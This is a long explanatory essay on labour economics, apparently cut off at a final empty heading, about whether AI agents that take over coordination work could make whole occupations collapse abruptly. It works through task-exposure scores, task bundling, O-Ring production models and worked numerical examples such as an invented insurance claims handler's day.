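# Whether automating coordination work turns gradual task automation into abrupt job loss

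## How job forecasts count tasks, and the claim that coordination could overturn them

Economists who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment usually list the tasks in an occupation, judge which of them AI can do, and use the share it can do as a guide to how much the occupation will change. Better AI systems raise that share gradually, so these forecasts tend to show employment changing gradually too.

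A rival view is that coordination work is the main reason people still hold jobs in which AI can already do most of the separate tasks. Coordination work means putting tasks in order, passing on context, settling conflicts and combining the results. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results, might learn to do it. Whole occupations could then shrink within a few years, after a long period of little visible change.

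### From a list of tasks to an exposure score

A task is a distinct piece of work, such as drafting a report. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for one employer, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs. The standard US catalogue of tasks and occupations is the O*NET database, which the Department of Labor sponsors. Its 31.0 release, from August 2026, contains 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation titles. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *Task Statements* distinguishes core tasks, which must have a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, from supplemental tasks.

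My Next Move's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, & Investigators*, a page on a government careers site, shows the level of detail in these task lists. Insurance adjusters examine claims forms to determine coverage, report findings from investigations, pay claims within their authority, and confer with lawyers about claims that need litigation. Conferring with lawyers is coordination work, but the page lists it like any other task.

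An exposure score turns such a list into a single number:

exposure = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is 1 if AI can do task i or speed it up substantially and 0 if it cannot, wᵢ is the task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a job has ten equally weighted tasks and nine are exposed (eᵢ = 1), its score is 9 × 0.1, or 90%. Other weights change the score slightly. If six of the ten tasks are core and count double, and the one unexposed task is core, the score is 14/16, or 87.5%.

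The scores now in circulation go back largely to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model sorted tasks into those with no exposure, those that an LLM alone could speed up this much, and those that an LLM could speed up this much only with additional software built on top of it. From these labels the researchers computed three measures. The lowest, α, counts only the tasks that an LLM alone can speed up. The highest, ζ, also counts the software-dependent tasks in full, while β, the one they mostly report, counts them at half weight.

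The choice of measure greatly affects the result. If an LLM alone speeds up three tasks in the ten-task job and another six need extra software, the job scores 30% on α, 60% on β and 90% on ζ. The well-known headline figures use β, by which about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed and about 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed. On the human ratings, the share of workers with half or more of their tasks exposed ranges from about 3% with the LLM alone to as much as 49% with all the complementary software. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* puts the equivalent range for jobs at 1.8% to just over 46%.

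Newer measures are built the same way. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates each task by whether AI could learn it through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it still takes importance-weighted means over 17,951 pairs of occupation and task. Average exposure is 29.0, 29.3 or 33.1, depending on which of three AI models does the rating. Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure" draws on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do at work, but it still gives a zero to any task with a β below 0.5 in the 2023 ratings, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains.

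The original rubric has held up less well than the architecture. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which Yin and colleagues had three recent models apply the 2023 rubric. The models' mean exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and their scores differed most for supervisory roles and for occupations that mix cognitive with physical work. Supervisors spend much of their time coordinating, so the scores are least reliable for the jobs that matter most to the claim that coordination could overturn the forecasts.

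### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

Eloundou and colleagues stated that they were measuring technical capacity. Their definition does not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, and they made no prediction about timing. A job can be 90% exposed and still lose far less than 90% of its work. If each task in the ten-task job takes an hour and AI halves the time for nine of them, the job shrinks from ten hours to five and a half, a saving of 45%.

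Whether the saving leads to job losses depends on demand. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become able to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the lower price attracts enough new customers, it hires more workers. Suppose 100 people do the ten-task job, and the price of their output falls in proportion to the labour it needs. The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, employment settles at about 74. At 1 it stays at 100, and at 1.5 it rises to about 135, although the exposure score is 90% in all three cases.

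Firms also have to adopt the technology. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, objects that the prevailing scores assess whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide how likely automation is and how fast it happens.

Demand and adoption affect how much employment changes, but the change looks gradual because of an assumption in the formula itself. A weighted sum treats tasks as separable, meaning that automating one has no effect on the value or difficulty of the others. Suppose AI takes over the tasks in the ten-task job completely, one after another, with demand fixed. If the tasks are separable, each automated task removes ten of the 100 workers, leaving ten after nine tasks, and steady progress in AI produces steady job loss. Now suppose the tenth task occupies a person for as long as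 the work lasts. Automating the first nine tasks might then eliminate no jobs, and automating the tenth would eliminate all 100. After nine tasks, the score is 90% in both cases. Using it as a forecast in the second case would overstate the losses up to that point and miss the loss of all 100 jobs when the last task is automated.

There are good reasons to doubt separability. Imas calls it "almost certainly wrong for most real-world jobs", since a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe has not made most of a dinner. Such tasks are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are done well. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, multiply task qualities instead of adding them, and conclude that linear exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements. In their model, firms may have to automate several tasks at once even though the machines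 improve smoothly. *Workflows and Automation* describes a similar pattern, which arises because people who do one task get better at related ones. Workers may therefore keep doing tasks that a machine could take over, because the practice helps with the rest. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster then adds little output, and automating the remainder adds more.

The order of tasks also matters. In an example from MIT Sloan, lecturing and tutoring involve similar tasks, but a lecturer prepares material in advance, while a tutor goes back and forth with a student throughout. The lecturer's preparation is easier to hand over to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on the order of tasks, in which firms group steps into jobs by weighing the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordination.

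Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if occupations do not really break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". They also noticed that human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating activities such as meetings and negotiations, where an LLM could in theory help but several people would have to change their habits first. Lund and colleagues write that a task list misses the "connective tissue" between its items.

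### The rival claim as four premises

Dropping separability does not by itself give abrupt job loss. It only allows for it. To get from "tasks hang together" to "occupations could collapse", the rival claim needs all of the following:

1. Coordination work is what still keeps people in exposed jobs.
2. AI agents will acquire it in many jobs at about the same time.
3. Firms will act on it quickly.
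4. Higher demand will not absorb the displaced workers.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, formalize the claim that coordination could overturn forecasts based on counting tasks. Their model separates competence, which raises a firm's output at any size, from coordination, which governs how well output holds up as the firm grows. In the model, employment falls gradually when AI displaces people within firms that use both, and suddenly when AI-only firms undercut firms that employ people. They present these outcomes as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

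Imas and colleagues argue that people remain employed because AI, though it now matches or beats them in many domains, is still fairly poor at coordinating. They see the result in today's labour market, where AI has had no big effects on employment and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising. This reading is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if firms were slow to adopt AI, or if licensing rules and customers' preferences kept people in their jobs. If one of those is the real obstacle to automation, agents that coordinate well will change less than the claim implies.

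The argument that AI would automate coordination in every industry at once depends on how easily models can be copied. A firm cannot duplicate an experienced manager, but it can run any number of copies of an AI model for the price of the computing power, and a better model becomes available to every industry at the same time. *Organizing Intelligence* assumes this by modeling a single type of machine with a single coordination score. Real coordination is probably less uniform. It depends partly on knowing which colleague to ask and which written rule nobody follows, and that knowledge differs between a hospital ward and a software team. To the extent that AI agents must learn it separately in each workplace, occupations would be automated one after another over many years.

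One argument for rapid adoption is based on firms' incentives. Imas imagines that automating one task costs a firm $10 million. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm gains little. If the task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole wage, so it has far more reason to invest. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that such jobs would disappear with "extreme abruptness", because nobody would invest until the whole job was close to being automated. But organisations can take a long time to act on even a strong incentive. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT labour economist David Autor concedes that economists know almost nothing yet about how AI adoption changes organisations, and notes that in the past organisations have had to change before they could use new technology.

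The rival claim differs most from the usual account in how it treats demand. In the calculator example, higher sales save jobs because each extra calculator still needs some human labour. Once AI does every task, including coordination, extra sales need no extra people, so even very elastic demand doesn't protect the occupation. Its workers would have to find work elsewhere, in tasks that still need people or in new ones. The premise that higher demand won't save jobs is therefore fairly safe for an occupation that AI has taken over entirely, but much less safe for the economy as a whole.

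### What counts as abrupt

People on both sides of this argument often mean different things by a sudden change. If a firm dismisses its claims department in an afternoon, the change is sudden for that firm, but the number of claims adjusters in the country may barely fall.

| Level | What an abrupt change means |
|---|---|
| Task | AI goes from mostly failing at the task to doing it acceptably within months |
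| Job | An employer abolishes or rebuilds one person's position in a single step, instead of removing tasks from it over years |
| Workplace | A firm or site sheds most of its staff in an occupation in one reorganisation |
| Occupation | Employment across all employers falls much faster than the change in AI capability that set off the fall |
| Economy | Many occupations fall together, faster than displaced workers can find other work |

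"Abrupt job loss" here means a sudden loss of jobs within an occupation. Almost every dismissal is sudden for the person dismissed, so abruptness at the level of a single job is too common to be informative. At the level of the economy, an abrupt change might not appear in headcounts at all. Autor describes a "phase transition" that occurs when no task requires people any longer. Until then, a worker's contribution grows with total output, because human tasks are the bottleneck. Afterwards, a worker is worth only the computing resources they save, however rich the economy becomes. Autor adds that there would still be plenty of work, so the harm would be to the value of labour and the distribution of income.

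The speed of decline in different occupations can be compared using the 90–10 time, the number of years employment takes to fall from 90% to 10% of its peak. Starting at 90% excludes ordinary fluctuations, and stopping at 10% excludes the small remnant that can linger for decades. An occupation that loses 5% of its remaining workers every year has a 90–10 time of about 43 years. At 10% a year it is 21 years, at 20% about ten, and at 50% a little over three. The 10% rate is a useful benchmark because it requires no dismissals if a tenth of the workers leave each year and employers stop hiring. Much faster declines generally require layoffs or closures. The official US employment projections listed in O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) run from 2025 to 2035, and an occupation shrinking by 20% a year could fall from 90% to 10% of its peak within that period.

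The 90–10 time has to be compared with the number of years over which the relevant AI capability changed. A five-year fall is abrupt if the capability built up over twenty years, but not if it arrived within five. The measure also misses drops in wages and hours when headcount holds, and it can be distorted because statistical agencies sometimes redefine an occupation partway through its decline. An occupation that levels off at 30% of its peak has no 90–10 time, however steep the drop, so the time it took to fall from 90% to 50% has to be used instead.

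## What coordination work is and why tasks stay together in one job

The premise of the rival claim is that coordination keeps people in jobs whose separate tasks AI can already do. In their 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that do not depend on each other need no coordination.

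Malone and Crowston describe several common dependencies. Two activities may need the same scarce resource, such as a machine or an hour of somebody's time. One activity may produce what another uses, so the first has to finish in time and its result has to reach the right person in a usable form. Some activities have to happen at the same time, as in a meeting. When several activities serve one goal, somebody has to choose the goal and break it into pieces. People mostly notice coordination when it fails, such as when they are stuck on a runway because the airline can't find a gate for their plane.

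### Within one worker, between workers and between firms

Because this definition refers to activities rather than people, it covers a worker who organizes only their own tasks. An earlier definition of Malone's, from 1988, excluded such a worker because it counted only the extra information processing that several actors do and a single actor with the same goals would not.

Coordinating tasks takes little effort when one worker does them all, and it is hard to notice. An insurance claims handler who took a claimant's call in the morning already knows what the claimant said when writing the decision letter. If AI writes the letter instead, somebody has to pass on the information from the call. Automating a task can therefore add coordination work to a job, and this work isn't included in a count of tasks.

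The amount of coordination between workers depends on how their work fits together. In 1967, the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence. It is pooled when people share a resource but otherwise work separately, like two handlers who draw on one budget. It is sequential when one person has to wait for another, like a handler who needs a surveyor's report. It is reciprocal when each needs input from the other, like a handler and a lawyer who keep revising a settlement offer. Rules can deal with much of the pooled kind and schedules with much of the sequential kind, but reciprocal interdependence usually requires people to keep adjusting to one another.

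*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's prediction that organisations group positions to minimise coordination costs. They would first group positions that depend on each other's work (reciprocal interdependence), then positions where one depends on another's output (sequential interdependence), and group by similarity only where neither is present. Thompson was writing about groups of positions, but the reasoning also applies to tasks within a single job, so tasks that need constant adjustment to each other tend to go to the same person.

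Managers do much of the coordination between workers, and predictions that computers would replace them go back to 1958. Malone and Crowston report that this did not happen for several decades, although many people thought it had begun with the layoffs of the 1980s and 1990s. In one company they studied, a computer conferencing system helped remove a layer of middle managers, but several years later the company had created almost as many new posts for staff specialists at the same grade. They interpret this as a shift of managerial resources from passing on messages to analysis that the company would not have attempted before. Farach (2026) models AI similarly in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. In the model, lower coordination costs let each manager supervise more people, and new tasks can also appear.

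Coordination between firms includes finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the work. It often costs more than coordination within a firm, so Malone and Crowston expect firms to buy more from outside and shrink as computers make both kinds cheaper. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, travel agents' share of reservations rose from 35% to 70%. Cheaper coordination moved this work to outside travel agents and, for a time, gave them more to do.

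### A claims handler's day

The day below is invented, but its tasks resemble those that the US government lists for insurance adjusters.

| Minutes | Activity | Coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Decides which of 40 open files to work on first | Yes, among own tasks |
| 60 | Checks a water-damage claim against the policy | No |
| 45 | Phones the claimant and the plumber, whose accounts of the leak conflict | Partly |
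| 15 | Finds a time when the claimant and an outside surveyor can both be at the house | Yes, between firms |
| 60 | Works out a settlement | No |
| 45 | Attends a team meeting and takes over files from a colleague going on leave | Yes, between workers |
| 45 | Reads those files to find out what the colleague had promised | Yes, between workers |
| 75 | Writes decision letters | No |
| 15 | Asks a supervisor to approve a payment above the handler's limit | Yes, between workers |
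| 30 | Discusses a disputed claim with an outside lawyer | Yes, between firms |
| 30 | Writes notes for whoever opens the file next | Yes, between workers |

If only arranging, meeting and conferring with other people counts, coordination takes 105 of the 450 minutes, or 23%. The share rises to 47% if sorting files, the reading and the notes also count, and to 57% if the phone calls do too. The calls are hard to classify because they combine finding out when the leak began, which is the core of the handler's job, with reconciling two people's accounts, which is coordination. Malone and Crowston accept that there is no single right way to divide a situation into activities.

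Real measurements have the same difficulty, and there does not seem to be a sound estimate of how much working time coordination takes across the economy. The best evidence covers only a small part of coordination. *Worker Skills and Organizational Spillovers* (Espinosa and Stanton) used email data to trace the effects of a randomised training programme in a Colombian government agency. Trained workers produced more and sent fewer emails to their managers, whose productivity rose as the emails declined. The gains to managers were nearly as large as the direct gains from training. This is good causal evidence that dealing with subordinates' questions substantially reduced managers' productivity in that agency, but it doesn't show what share of anyone's day coordination took.

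Job advertisements are weak evidence of which tasks a job combines. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job ads, finds that technical requirements increasingly appear in the same ad as coordination, documentation and compliance. According to the study, however, language about coordination and reporting is among the most formulaic in job ads, so the pattern might reflect boilerplate.

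*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) provides better evidence on how common bundles are. Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories, had an LLM estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category, and checked the results against sources including workers' time diaries. They found that a single category takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations.

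### What holds a bundle together

A bundle is a set of tasks that stay in one person's job because separating them is costly. Many economic models simply assume bundling. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) describes the assumption that a job requires several tasks, which nobody can trade outside the relationship between that worker and that firm.

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the size of the market, the traditional explanation since Adam Smith, limits specialisation less often than other factors do, especially the cost of coordinating specialists whose tasks are complementary. Suppose one handler needs 60 minutes for an insurance claim. Two specialists, one who investigates and one who settles, would need 50 minutes between them, plus time for the second to read what the first found. If the reading takes 15 minutes,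 the total is 65 minutes and the insurer keeps a single job. If it takes five, the total is 55 and the insurer divides the job.

In this example, the best way to organize the whole office changes when handoff time falls below ten minutes. Reducing it from 15 minutes to 11 is not enough, but a further reduction to nine is. Even then, reorganizing would save the insurer only one minute per claim, so it has little reason to hurry. Firms may therefore respond gradually even when the best arrangement changes abruptly.

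Lost context is one reason to keep tasks together, and the economist Luis Garicano gives others in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Firms often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need, because a routine call may turn into a much harder problem. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating delicate work from routine work would require frequent switching between AI and people, and that coordinating this would cost too much.

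Doing one task can also make a person better at another. In Garicano's example, a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking with the patient and reviewing the record.

Liability is another reason tasks stay together in one job. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the error. Banks, regulators and clients want someone to be accountable, so firms have a reason to keep the person who signs involved in the work.

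### Weak bundles and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) applies these ideas in a model of a job with two tasks. AI can either assist with one task while the worker still does the whole job, or perform that task alone while a person does the other. The outcome depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks. In a weak bundle, separation costs little, so AI takes over a task and the job narrows. Employment can then fall if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker, who keeps a larger share of the revenue.

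A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how much protection this might give. Suppose an insurer has 100 handlers who spend half their time investigating and half settling, and the number of claims is fixed. If the bundle is weak and AI does all the investigating, the insurer needs only 50 handlers. If the bundle is strong and AI only cuts investigation time by 30%, it needs 85, so a strong bundle reduces job losses but doesn't rule them out.

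Pay can fall too. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a July 2026 talk in which Garicano said that the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordination costs fall, AI takes more of the tasks and leaves "shells" of jobs. More people can do those, so the old job's pay premium disappears. Garicano otherwise expects most jobs to survive, but this argument comes close to the rival claim.

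Garicano's main example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Once customers could search and book online, they no longer needed an agent to buy tickets, and employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved upmarket and charge planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, although part of that rise may reflect lower-paid agents leaving. Accountants have a strong bundle because they apply tax law to particular clients and can be held legally liable for the audits they sign. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth for accountants and auditors through 2034, but a 6% fall for bookkeeping and similar clerks.

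These examples fit the theory, but they are weak tests of it. The accounting figures are projections, and we judge the travel agents' bundle to be weak largely because we know what happened to it. In 1994 Malone and Crowston cited travel agents as an occupation that computers had helped to expand. A convincing test would measure how costly a job is to unbundle before AI reaches it, and measurements of coordination are not yet good enough for that.

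Workers in the same occupation may also fare very differently. Freund and Mann use the wages and job choices of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate people's skills at different tasks, then simulate LLMs automating information processing. In the simulation, people in highly exposed office jobs who specialise in information processing leave and lose pay. Those who are good at coordination and dealing with customers stay and earn more, because they spend more time on what they do best. The largest gains go to people who move into these jobs from other occupations, having previously lacked the skills that AI now supplies.

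Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so the newcomers do not lower anyone's pay. Their scenario also leaves coordination largely to people. By the same logic, AI that automated coordination would hurt the workers who specialise in it, including many of those who gain in the first scenario.

### Why automating the first tasks may add almost nothing

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* models how practice at one task helps with others. He gives a simple example in a note that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, and AI takes over the writing. If the programmer debugs unfamiliar code just as quickly, the day's work takes half a day. If the programmer debugs someone else's code only half as fast, debugging takes the whole day and AI saves no time.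 This loss of speed also explains why "coder" and "debugger" are not separate jobs.

The effect is easier to see with more tasks. Suppose a job has four two-hour tasks, and each task the worker stops doing makes every remaining task take 40 minutes longer. The table shows how many of 100 workers an employer would still need to produce the same output, for this job and for one whose tasks don't affect one another.

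| Tasks automated | Hours of human work per job | Workers needed | Workers needed if tasks are separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 6⅔ | 83 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Automating the first two tasks eliminates 17 jobs, and automating the last two eliminates 83. As long as workers keep doing automatable tasks for practice, a firm can own capable AI and barely use it. Trammell adds that if machines learn from their own and each other's experience, automating two jobs will have more than twice the impact of automating one.

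Trammell reports that a study by Shen and Tamkin found roughly the effect the model predicts. The size of the spillover surely varies. A programmer may learn a lot from writing the code, but a claims handler probably learns little from typing the claimant's address. AI that explains its work well would weaken the effect, because the person doing the remaining tasks would need less practice to understand that work. The theory gives the strongest reason so far to expect delayed and then faster job loss in some occupations, but it doesn't show how many it describes.

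### How AI can redraw jobs without automating a task

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models the same trade-off in a labour market where a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving easy work to a senior claims handler wastes expensive time, but anyone else who takes it on has to reconstruct what has already happened in the file. Firms weigh the wasted wages against the lost context when they divide tasks into jobs, so AI that only reduces the loss of context, perhaps just by summarising each claim well, can change that division without automating any of the tasks.

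Whether easier coordination narrows jobs or broadens them is less certain. In the two-specialist example, easier handoffs make it worthwhile to divide the job. Demirer and colleagues also find that AI can weaken the reason for bundling, because idle time at a handoff costs less when AI has made the waiting worker's job less skilled. But Dessein and Santos's *The Demand for Coordination* finds that easier communication often leads to less specialisation. In their model, intensive communication between colleagues works best alongside broad jobs, and a firm may switch abruptly from rigid, specialised roles to flexible ones. Both effects seem plausible. Summaries that take little effort to produce make it easier to pass a claim along a line of specialists, but also for one handler to take on several kinds of claim.

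Early evidence from freelance work points towards broader combinations of tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares postings that involve AI with other postings. The AI-related postings include slightly more tasks on average, and they more often combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. Among fixed-price postings for the same type of work in the same month, budgets are about 52% higher for those that involve AI. Clients choose which projects involve AI, so these differences do not show that AI caused the rebundling. Freelance projects are also much easier to redesign than permanent jobs.

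Gans also distinguishes smooth from sudden reorganisation. Usually, steady technological progress shifts the content of jobs steadily, and redrawing the boundaries between jobs saves firms little. Sudden changes occur when a machine has standardised interfaces, which allow a firm to split the job around it, or when the number of separate jobs changes. Even a strong bundle may protect only the people at the top. If a senior handler starts using AI for the initial checks, the assistant who used to do them loses their job while the senior handler stays employed.

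### Which bonds a capable agent would break

Several of the forces that keep tasks together in one job depend on handoffs between people and AI. An agent that works on a claim from first call to final letter never has to hand the file over, if it can keep track of everything relevant. The Hangzhou manager's objection to frequent switching would no longer apply if AI could handle both the delicate calls and the routine ones. Learning spillovers protect the worker's role only while some tasks in the cluster still need a person. Once AI does them all, it gains the experience instead of the worker. These forces could therefore stay strong while AI improves and then disappear at about the same time within a given job, which is the pattern the rival claim depends on.

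Agents would still lack some context. Garicano points out that people in organisations withhold knowledge when sharing it would weaken their bargaining position, and that they share it with those they trust. A surveyor might tell a familiar handler, but never put in writing, that a builder tends to inflate invoices. Such knowledge matters more for senior managers than for most claims handlers, and it would matter less if the people they deal with were using agents too.

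Authority is harder to transfer. Contracts and procedures never cover every situation, so someone needs the right to decide the rest, and Garicano argues that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily from someone who will bear the consequences. Courts, professional licences and company law took centuries to make human managers accountable, and AI has no equivalent. But many decisions in ordinary jobs rest on authority the employer has delegated, such as a claims handler's power to approve payments up to a limit. An insurer could probably delegate much of that authority to software and take responsibility for the results itself.

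Liability would outlast large improvements in AI, because it depends on law and contracts. But it protects the signer's role much better than the number of people in that role. If a claim takes a handler 60 minutes and an AI agent can do everything except a five-minute review and signature, about eight handlers could process the same number of claims as 100 do now. A legal duty to examine the whole file would preserve far more jobs than a duty to sign it.

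Customers would also still prefer dealing with a person, whose time is harder to cut because it is part of what the customer buys. Garicano cites research by Imas and Mandel in which the premium people pay for an exclusive good fell by half when a machine made it. That result concerns scarce goods, so it probably applies more to bespoke tailoring than to insurance. Someone whose house has burned down may well want to talk to a person, while someone with a cracked windscreen probably just wants the money quickly.

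## How one remaining task can hold a whole job in place

A single remaining task, such as a signature that the law requires from a person, can keep someone employed and, under some conditions, make them more valuable. The economic argument starts from a formula Michael Kremer proposed to explain, among other things, why some countries are much richer than others.

### Multiplying instead of adding

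Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Leaving capital aside, expected output from a process with n tasks is:

output = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is output per worker when every task is done perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done that task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who always reduces the product's value by 5%, or one who works perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%.

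Small flaws in each task compound. If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.95, the product keeps 60% of its value, and at 0.99 it keeps 90%. If nine tasks are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the product loses half its value, although the average quality is 0.95. Extra staff don't help in Kremer's model, because it assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

Multiplication also means that improving one task adds more value when the others are done well. Raising the tenth task's quality from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 40% of the product's full value if the other nine are perfect, but only about 5% if each is at 0.8. Kremer used this to explain why firms group highly skilled workers together. By the same reasoning, the better machines become at nine tasks, the more a firm gains from having the tenth done well.

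### What a worker does with the time saved

In Kremer's basic model each worker does one task. Gans and Goldfarb give one worker several tasks and a fixed number of hours, so a machine that takes over one task also frees time for the rest. They call this the focus mechanism. As Imas sets out the model, a worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each, and the quality of a task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. If machines of quality m take over k tasks, output becomes:

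output = mᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In this example, a worker has five hours to do five tasks, and a = 1, so the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Without machines, the worker spends an hour on each task and output is 1. The table shows output at four levels of machine quality, where m = 1 matches the worker's original quality.

| Tasks automated | Output | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
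|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.44m | 1.22 | 2.44 | 4.88 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 4.63m² | 1.16 | 4.63 | 18.5 | 116 |
| 3 | 6.25m³ | 0.78 | 6.25 | 50 | 781 |
| 4 | 5m⁴ | 0.31 | 5 | 80 | 3,125 |
| 5 (no worker) | m⁵ | 0.03 | 1 | 32 | 3,125 |

A machine half as good as the worker is worth using for one task, because the worker can then spend an extra quarter of an hour on each of the other four. The machine needs only 41% of the worker's quality to be worth using. If machines cost nothing, the firm automates one task when the machine is half as good as the worker (m = 0.5), three when it is equally good (m = 1) and four when it is twice as good (m = 2).

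The return to automating a task therefore depends on which tasks the firm has already automated. At m = 1, the first machine adds 1.44 to output, the second adds 2.19, the third adds 1.62 and the fourth subtracts 1.25, but a linear exposure score weights all four equally.

Firms can also adopt automation in jumps. Suppose each machine costs 1, in the same units as output. At machine quality m = 0.81, automating one task leaves the firm with 0.98 after paying for the machine, which is less than it gets with no automation. Automating two tasks leaves it with 1.04, which is more. As machine quality rises smoothly, the firm therefore goes straight from no automated tasks to two. This jump happens because automation gives the worker more time for the remaining tasks, whereas the jumps in *Workflows and Automation* depend on practice.

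The worker's pay can also rise. With three tasks automated at m = 1, the firm produces 6.25 with the worker and 1 without, so it could pay the worker several times the original output. Whether it does depends on how many other people could do the two remaining tasks.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans points out that lawyers left with that 10% might do better work for more clients, or might just have less work and need fewer colleagues. He also draws on *Expertise* (2025), in which Autor and Thompson ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. If bookkeeping software leaves a clerk with the difficult exceptions, fewer people qualify for the job, so pay can rise while employment falls. Pay can fall and employment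 rise if AI takes the difficult part, because more people then qualify.

Some evidence supports the pay result. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) use job advertisements to argue that automation raises demand for detailed skills that strongly affect pay. Radiology also fits. Imas counts more than 870 AI tools for radiology that US regulators have approved, yet Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance describes radiology as one of the best-paid medical specialties, with record hiring. But job advertisements don't show what happens to people already in the job, and radiologists also benefit from licensing rules and growing demand for scans.

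### Why the last worker is hard to replace

A firm cannot profitably automate the last task with a machine that is only as good as the worker originally was. By then the worker spends all five hours on that task and has reached a quality of 5, so switching to a machine with m = 1 would cut output from 5 to 1.

In the example, the firm goes from three automated tasks to four at m = 1.25, then keeps the same headcount and number of automated tasks until m reaches about 5. Machine quality quadruples over that range, which would take about seven and a half years at 20% improvement a year. At m = 5, output is 3,125 with or without the worker. Just above that, the worker's five hours lower output, and employment in the job goes from one to zero. The exact switching point also depends on the worker's wage and the price of a fifth machine.

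Pay might give little warning of job loss. The worker's contribution is the output the firm would lose without them, 5m⁴ − m⁵. It is 48 at m = 2, peaks at 256 when m = 4, and is zero at m = 5. Gans makes the same point more cautiously, arguing that once full automation becomes credible, the worker may be contributing more even as the firm's alternative improves, so the effect on wages is hard to predict. The economics blog Marginal Revolution presented Gans and Goldfarb's abstract as one more sign that labour's share of income is "unlikely to collapse". That is a fair reading while some task still needs a person, but the model doesn't support it once none does.

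The long wait depends on quality rising in proportion to the time spent, which is often not the case. Five hours of work won't improve a signature, though they may improve a negotiating strategy. If no task gets any better after two hours, a machine only has to reach a quality of 2 to replace the worker, so the job is much less protected. The final step is also larger, because the firm goes directly from three automated tasks to five.

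The worker could also spend the freed time on more products instead of better ones. With four tasks automated at m = 1, a worker can spend five hours on one product or one hour on each of five. If customers want only the old quantity at the old quality, an employer with 100 such workers now needs 20, because each product takes one hour of work instead of five. The other 80 jobs disappear before AI can do the last task, and only the remaining 20 depend on that task.

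### Other ways of combining tasks

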